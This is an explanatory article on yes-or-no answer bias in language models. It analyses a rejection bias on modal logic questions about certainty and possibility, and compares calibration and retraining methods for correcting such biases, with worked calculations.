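Difficulty alone also wouldn't produce a lean towards No. A model that couldn't follow the arguments and guessed would average about 0.50. To average 0.25, it would also have to tend to say No when unsure, as some models did on factual questions outside their knowledge. The result would then still reflect a rejection bias, which the difficulty of the arguments exposed.

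### Almost the same answer to a valid argument and a fallacy

The best evidence for a bias comes from a further test in which Wang and Shi kept the conclusion the same and changed the premises. The conclusion was that one person is certainly doing something, such as "It's certain that Coy is making dinner." In the valid argument, the first premise is that either it's certain that Freddy is going shopping or it's certain that Coy is making dinner. The second is that it's uncertain whether Freddy is going shopping. The fallacy keeps the second premise but replaces the first with "It's certain that if Freddy is not going shopping, then Coy is making dinner," which means only that it's certain that at least one of the two is happening.

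The relative probability of Yes was only 0.060 lower for the fallacy than for the valid argument, while accuracy was 0.312 higher. Together these differences give the approximate values. If y is the relative probability of Yes for the valid argument, then accuracy is y for the valid argument and 1 − (y − 0.060) for the fallacy, so:

1 − (y − 0.060) − y = 0.312

y = 0.374

The models gave Yes a relative probability of about 0.37 when it was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. They did better on the fallacy mainly because they leaned towards No in both cases. Wang and Shi conclude that this rejection bias makes it hard to tell whether the models recognise the fallacy.

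The two first premises differ only in what "certain" applies to, and models often confuse them. Holliday and colleagues asked models whether, if an envelope must be either upstairs or under a bed, it follows that either it must be upstairs or it must be under a bed. It doesn't follow, since it may not be known which place the envelope is in, but almost all the models answered that it did. A model that treats the two premises as equivalent will give similar answers to Wang and Shi's valid argument and fallacy. If it takes both premises in the weaker sense, that it's certain one of two things is happening but perhaps not certain which, it will answer No to both arguments even if it has no bias.

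A third argument in the same test makes a general refusal less likely. It keeps the first premise of the fallacy but changes the second to "It's certain that Freddy is not going shopping", so the conclusion that Coy is certainly making dinner now follows. The regression estimate for Yes is about 0.55, which is 0.173 higher than for the first valid argument. The models were 23 points more likely to accept this claim of certainty here than after the fallacy. The estimate is also not far below the one for plain arguments with "or", about 0.61, although that comes from a different regression.

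A model could produce this increase just by matching words, because both premises of the third argument contain "certain", like the conclusion, whereas the other two arguments contain "uncertain". The increase therefore doesn't prove that the models followed the argument. Either way, the tendency to answer No depends on the premises as well as on the word "certain" in the conclusion.

The possibility questions in this test contain another marking error. Wang and Shi treat "it's possible that q" as a valid conclusion from "it's possible that p or q" and "it's possible that not p". Let p be "Freddy goes shopping" and q be "Coy makes dinner". If Freddy may or may not go shopping and Coy can't possibly make dinner, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. The models scored 0.071 lower here than on the basic possibility argument, perhaps partly because they correctly rejected the inference.

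### Models that accept too much

In the envelope question, the models accepted a conclusion with two *must*s that did not follow, which is evidence that they do not reject necessity in general. They also wrongly inferred from "the envelope might be upstairs and it might be under a bed" that it might be both upstairs and under a bed. Models up to the level of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B made these errors.

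Holliday and colleagues also found that the wording of a denial can change a model's answer. In one problem, the first premise is that either a dog called Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. Adding "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden" led many models to conclude that Fido is inside. Adding "Fido might not be in the garden" often did not, although the models generally agreed that "might not" implies "not must". Philosophers dispute whether either version is valid, since someone who doesn't know where Fido is could accept both premises without concluding that he is inside. Because models respond differently to "might not" and "not must", they may also respond differently to "uncertain whether" and "not certain that".

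Models can also be too willing to draw conclusions when they aren't answering Yes or No. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) gave Google's PaLM 2 models pairs of premises such as "all bakers are artists" and "some bakers are chemists". The models could choose one of eight conclusions or "nothing follows". Nothing follows in 37 of the 64 kinds of problem, but the models almost never chose that option. People were also reluctant to choose it, but much less so.

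Newer models also lean towards Yes on formal questions about possible worlds. Andrieu and Sileo published accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was Yes and those whose right answer was No. When the stated rule was that every world is accessible from itself, and the models answered without reasoning, the figures were:

| Model | Accuracy when Yes was right | Accuracy when No was right |
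|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a readable answer every time, so it must have said Yes to about 97% of the questions whose right answer was No. A model would also accept too many inferences if it used extra rules it wasn't given, but this explanation is less likely because the models' answers tended to match systems with few rules when Andrieu and Sileo left the rules out.

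Reasoning greatly reduced these errors. With it, DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 4.4% to 88.1% on the balanced pairs and from 5.8% to 92.5% on a larger set of pairs about accessibility rules. These prompts describe accessible worlds rather than using the word "certain", so they don't repeat Wang and Shi's test. But the results show that answers about necessity given without reasoning can lean strongly towards Yes.

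### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would use the same simple argument for every kind of conclusion, with each kind following validly in half of its questions. For example, the first premise could be "If the light is on, it's certain that John is reading." The second would be "The light is on" in the valid version and "The light is off" in the fallacy. Other versions would replace "certain" with "not certain", "possible" or "impossible", or leave out the modal word. The modal word would appear only in the conclusion and where the first premise states that conclusion, so a reader could not confuse "certain that A or B" with "certain that A or certain that B". Using modus ponens would also avoid the faulty modus tollens.

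With Yes right half the time for every conclusion, the explanations predict different shares of Yes, compared with the plain version:

| Explanation | Certain | Not certain | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection bias under necessity | Lower | Lower | Similar | Similar |
| Wariness of strong claims | Lower | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Faulty wording in the original questions | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |

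If necessity is simply harder for the models, their sensitivity should fall, meaning they separate valid arguments from fallacies less well. Their criterion would shift only if they also favoured one answer when unsure. Adding a fifth conclusion, "uncertain whether", would show how much the original wording mattered. If models rejected it much more often than "not certain that", wariness of strong claims would better explain the original result.

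A lower share of Yes for both "certain" and "not certain" would still not show that the models avoid the word Yes. The experimenter would need to repeat the questions with the letters A and B as answers, swapping their meanings and printed order. If the models no longer chose the answer meaning No more often, the tendency would come from the words Yes and No; otherwise, the models would be rejecting the inference.

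The analysis should estimate the necessity effect separately for each model, because o1 and Gemini did not lean the way the other ten did. Running each model with and without reasoning would show whether the effect is limited to immediate answers. Enough people should answer the same questions to detect a lean as large as the one in the basketball experiment, where the share of Yes answers was 18 points lower for "must" than for "can".

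## Correcting a bias towards Yes or No

The simplest way to correct an answer bias is to estimate how far a model leans towards Yes or No regardless of the question, then adjust its answers to remove that lean. This requires access to the model's probabilities. Other methods also need sample questions, known right answers or the ability to retrain the model.

The subtraction is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of P(Yes) ÷ P(No). Log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally probable, positive when Yes is more probable and negative when No is. The correction is:

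corrected log-odds = log(P(Yes) ÷ P(No)) − offset

The offset is the model's estimated bias towards Yes or No. Subtracting it from each question's score changes how much evidence a Yes answer requires, but doesn't change how the questions rank by the probability of Yes.

### An offset from a prompt without content

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use*. In one case, GPT-3 had to label short reviews Positive or Negative after seeing two worked examples. To measure its bias toward either label, the researchers replaced the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%.

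The offset is therefore log(0.618 ÷ 0.382) = 0.48. If a real review gets a probability of 0.60 for Positive, its log-odds are 0.41, and the corrected value is 0.41 − 0.48 = −0.07. That corresponds to a probability of 0.48, so the label changes to Negative. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results from "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

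Contextual calibration can fail when a question compares two texts. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested it on QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. It lowered the accuracy of a small version of Google's PaLM 2 from 81.2% to 56.9%, but raised that of a larger version from 64.7% to 69.7%. The researchers suggest that when both texts are replaced with "N/A", a model may treat them as a real match.

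The correction has the same weakness on logic questions. If "N/A" replaces both premises and the conclusion in Wang and Shi's prompt, the conclusion repeats a premise and therefore follows from it. A model that answers Yes may be reasoning correctly, but the offset would treat that answer as bias.

### An offset from a batch of questions

Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the lean from real questions. Their method, batch calibration, averages the log-probability of each answer over a batch and subtracts the averages. With two answers, the offset is the average log-odds of the batch. In this invented example, it is 1.21:

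| Question | Relative probability of Yes | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.36 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.80 | 0.31 |

The correction keeps the first two of four Yes answers and changes the other two to No. This is an improvement if Yes was right for only the first two questions, but it creates two errors if Yes was right for all four.

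The method doesn't require the right answers, and about ten questions were enough for it to work well. Across 13 tasks, it raised the small PaLM 2's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. When some right answers are available, a tester can also choose how much of the offset to subtract. In a test with one set of worked examples, this raised the average from 74.3% to 75.3%.

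Correcting a bias can balance a model's answers without making them accurate. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied models that gave the same label whatever the text. When the labels were "yes" and "no", for example, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B answered "yes" to nearly all of 200 texts. Guo and Yuan tried to correct 45 such cases, with various labels. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the models' scores contained no information about the text, so balancing them could not produce correct answers.

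### Two sets of yes-or-no questions and 16 models

*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, by Om Bhatt and Anna Ivanova, used two sets of questions with equal numbers of Yes and No answers. COMPS-YNQ has 2,100 questions about the properties of things, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" EWoK-YNQ has 2,056 questions that each follow a sentence of context, as in "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?"

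The 16 models came from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. Each family supplied two sizes, and each size came in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The researchers asked every question alone and again after two worked examples, and took the more probable of Yes and No as the answer. They defined the bias as:

bias = (number of Yes answers − number of No answers) ÷ number of questions

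When half of the right answers are Yes, this measure equals Hasan and colleagues' bias score, which runs from −1 (always No) to +1 (always Yes).

There are two theories of why people tend to say yes. The social theory is that people want to be liked or to avoid confrontation. The distributional theory is that people hear "yes" more often than "no", so it becomes their default. Language models learn from text and have no social life, so a consistent lean towards Yes would support the distributional theory.

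The models had no consistent bias towards Yes. Without worked examples, all four families leaned towards Yes on COMPS-YNQ, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards No on EWoK-YNQ. This is evidence against the idea that models have one default answer for all questions. The researchers conclude that the human bias towards Yes is mainly social, but the evidence for this is indirect. They did not measure how often Yes follows questions in the models' training text, and that text differs from the conversations people learn from.

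The researchers then tried two corrections. The generic one estimates the lean from the probabilities of Yes and No when the model has no text in front of it at all. The dataset-specific one averages the log-probabilities over 80% of the questions and corrects the remaining 20%, repeating this until every question has had its turn. The table shows the relative change in the models' average bias and accuracy:

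| Questions | Generic: bias | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias | Specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS-YNQ, no examples | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| EWoK-YNQ, no examples | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| COMPS-YNQ, two examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| EWoK-YNQ, two examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

A change of −100% removes the average bias, and anything beyond that reverses it. The generic correction often reversed the bias, in one case leaving it about as large as the original but in the opposite direction. The specific correction nearly eliminated the average bias every time. The researchers report that individual models also ended up close to zero, so the low average isn't the result of opposite biases cancelling out.

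### Why accuracy rises less than bias falls

Removing a bias can change right answers as well as wrong ones. One example in the poster for *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* is "Sally pays salary to Harry. Is Sally Harry's boss?" The log-probability is −4.675 for Yes and −5.179 for No, so the log-odds are 0.50 and the model correctly answers Yes. If the average log-odds over the other questions were 0.80, subtracting it would give −0.30 and change the answer to No.

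Suppose a model answers Yes to 85 of 100 questions whose right answer is Yes, and to 45 of 100 whose right answer is No. Its accuracy is 70% and its bias is +0.30. To remove the bias, an offset must turn 30 of its 130 Yes answers into Nos. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, 17 of those 30 were wrong and 13 were right. Removing the bias therefore gains the model only four correct answers out of 200, which raises its accuracy to 72%.

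The gain is larger when a model distinguishes the two kinds of question well but has a strong bias. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, applied the dataset-specific method to 12 newer models, using only 100 balanced questions to estimate each offset. The table gives their results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of yes-or-no questions, with two worked examples in the prompt:

| Questions | Share of the commoner answer | Accuracy | After contextual calibration | After batch calibration | After RBCorr |
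|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.3% | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Short stories (bAbI) | 91.0% | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Properties (COMPS) | 68.5% | 79.0% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Context (EWoK) | 80.5% | 65.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

On the short stories, the model gave one answer 91% of the time. Its accuracy was 59%, the highest possible with that split, because that answer was correct for only half the questions. The model could tell questions whose answer was Yes from those whose answer was No, and the offset let its answers reflect this. By contrast, the instruction-tuned version was already almost balanced on COMPS, and correcting it left its accuracy at 86.3%.

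An offset seldom works outside the conditions in which a tester estimated it. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if the offset kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain in the new conditions. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, as did 10% of transfers between models in the same family or between prompts. A tester who changes the prompt therefore needs a new offset.

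An offset cannot help a model that says Yes more often when Yes is wrong than when it is right, because moving the cut-off leaves the questions ranked in the wrong order. Gemma 4 12B showed this pattern on questions containing "not correct" or "not valid", according to the benchmark's marking. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for this kind of limitation and proposes learning a fuller correction.

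### Correcting a total from written answers

When a model's probabilities are hidden, a tester can still correct the overall share of Yes answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates from human-labelled examples how often a model is right when the correct verdict is positive and when it is negative. In the notation used for yes-or-no questions, the relation is:

observed share of Yes = true share × Acc(Yes) + (1 − true share) × (1 − Acc(No))

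Suppose Acc(Yes) is 0.9, Acc(No) is 0.7 and the model answers Yes to 60% of new questions. The estimated share of questions whose correct answer is Yes is then (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5, but the calculation does not show which of the model's Yes answers are wrong.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses a similar method for models that approve other models' output too often. It assumes that the judge's two accuracies stay the same whichever model produced the output, and describes this as a strong assumption. Similarly, if the accuracies differed between plain claims and claims of certainty, the correction would be wrong for any new set of questions with a different mix of these claims.

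### Retraining the heads that favour No

A tester with access to a model's parameters can change the model itself. Yu and colleagues changed the attention heads that gave more weight to "No" than to "Yes" in the instructions. They collected questions whose answers the model knew, rewrote them so that "Yes" was correct, and kept the ones the model still answered "No". They then trained up to 30 heads on these questions, one head at a time, starting with the one that favoured "No" most.

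The researchers changed only the heads' query and key projections, the components that determine where each head directs its attention. To avoid creating the opposite bias, they undid any change that increased the attention to "No", and stopped once that attention fell below the lowest level seen on questions the model had answered correctly.

The safeguards did not always work. Yu and colleagues report precision, the share of Yes answers that were right, and recall, which is the same as Acc(Yes). Together with overall accuracy, these imply roughly the following:

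| Model and questions | | Acc(Yes) | Acc(No) | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge (StrategyQA) | Before | 0.80 | 0.94 | −0.14 | 87.1% |
| | After | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 87.7% |
| Mistral 7B, school maths (GSM8K) | Before | 0.16 | 0.85 | −0.68 | 50.1% |
| | After | 0.78 | 0.24 | +0.54 | 51.2% |

Retraining removed almost all of Llama's bias on the knowledge questions. On the maths problems, it turned Mistral's strong rejection bias into a strong affirmation bias. The retrained Mistral accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers, but Yu and colleagues count the change as an improvement because precision and recall moved closer together.

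Accuracy hardly changed for Llama or Mistral. Llama was already close to balanced, so there was little to gain. Mistral could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, since it solved only about 13% of the maths problems when it had to produce the answer itself. Retraining did little damage to other abilities, as no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.8 percentage points on three sets of questions that did not ask for Yes or No.

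### One offset for two modalities

A single offset cannot remove a bias that changes with modality. Suppose half of the right answers are Yes at each modality, and a model's average relative probability of Yes is 0.38 under necessity and 0.55 under possibility. These figures are invented, and for simplicity the calculation treats each average as if it were a single question:

| | Necessity | Possibility |
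|---|---|---|
| Relative probability of Yes | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Log-odds | −0.49 | +0.20 |
| Log-odds after subtracting −0.145 | −0.345 | +0.345 |
| Corrected relative probability | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The shared offset is the average of the two log-odds, −0.145. It moves both values by the same amount, so they stay 0.69 apart and can at best end up equally far from zero. This reduces the lean towards No under necessity from 12 points to 9, but increases the lean towards Yes under possibility from 5 points to 9.

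The same calculation raises Wang and Shi's average for necessity from 0.25 to about 0.29, for possibility from 0.54 to about 0.59, and for plain claims from 0.58 to about 0.63. Most of the rejection bias under necessity remains, and the affirmation biases for possibility and plain claims grow.

Separate offsets would solve this problem. In the invented example, subtracting −0.49 under necessity and +0.20 under possibility brings both averages to 0.50. But a tester would need a balanced set of questions for each modality. Bhatt and Ivanova recommend 100 questions, so three modalities would take 300 for every combination of model and prompt. The system would also have to recognise the modality of each new question, including claims that express certainty with "must" or "has to".

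The answers marked as correct also have to be right. Yes is the correct answer to only 37.5% of Wang and Shi's necessity questions as worded, so an offset that raised the average probability of Yes to 0.50 would create an affirmation bias of 12.5 points.

### Removing correct caution

Since No is often the right answer to questions about certainty, an offset estimated from ordinary questions could treat correct answers as a bias. Suppose a company asks a model 100 questions about whether something is certain, and Yes is right for only 20. The model answers all of them correctly, but 30 of the unsupported claims are close calls:

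| Questions | Relative probability of Yes | After batch calibration | After an offset from a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 supported claims | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 30 unsupported claims, close | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 50 unsupported claims, clear | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Batch calibration turns the 30 close calls into wrong Yes answers, so accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. The last column uses an offset computed from the same kinds of questions, but gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. This offset is much smaller, and all the answers stay correct.

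Even correcting the bias with a balanced set of examples can remove useful caution. When a model can't tell whether a claim of certainty is justified, leaning towards No will usually be right if most such claims are unjustified. This lean counts as a bias on a test where half of the claims are justified, but removing it could cause more errors in practice.

Models that judge other models' answers present a similar problem. They often prefer elaborate answers, which may be a bias or may reflect better content. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that a tester cannot tell these explanations apart from comparisons between answers alone, however many there are. The usual correction assumes that elaborate answers are no better on average. This correction improved results on a benchmark of misleadingly attractive answers, where that assumption was reasonable,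 and made them worse on two others.

Xu and colleagues suggest checking the correction against at least ten trusted labels, or showing the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content. The equivalent check for modality uses matched arguments with known answers to distinguish a model that rejects only unsupported claims of certainty from one that also rejects supported ones.

### Correcting the scores or changing the question

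A tester can also reduce the bias by changing the question, without using probabilities or an offset. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* added "(A) Yes (B) No" to yes-or-no questions so that models could answer with a letter. For three of the four models (all but Mistral), this reduced the lean towards No and improved performance in most cases. However, models can also prefer one letter, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on moral dilemmas, so a tester still has to balance which letter means Yes and the order in which the letters appear.

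Adding worked examples to the prompt is less reliable. In the tests on COMPS-YNQ and EWoK-YNQ, two examples reduced the bias in three model families but not in MPT. Examples can also create a bias. When Zhao and colleagues showed a small version of GPT-3 three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

For a system that always uses the same prompt and answers immediately, an offset estimated from balanced, labelled questions takes little effort and keeps the original wording. It suits a bias that is roughly the same for every kind of question the system receives. Changing the answer format is more practical for models that reason first or whose probabilities are unavailable. When the stakes justify the extra work, a tester can let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record the verdict.

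Someone comparing models may prefer to leave the bias uncorrected. Hasan and colleagues note that calibration can often remove a preference for Yes or No, but they report the preference through the competence floor instead. Chatbot users see uncorrected answers, so a corrected score would describe what the model can distinguish rather than the answers users will get.
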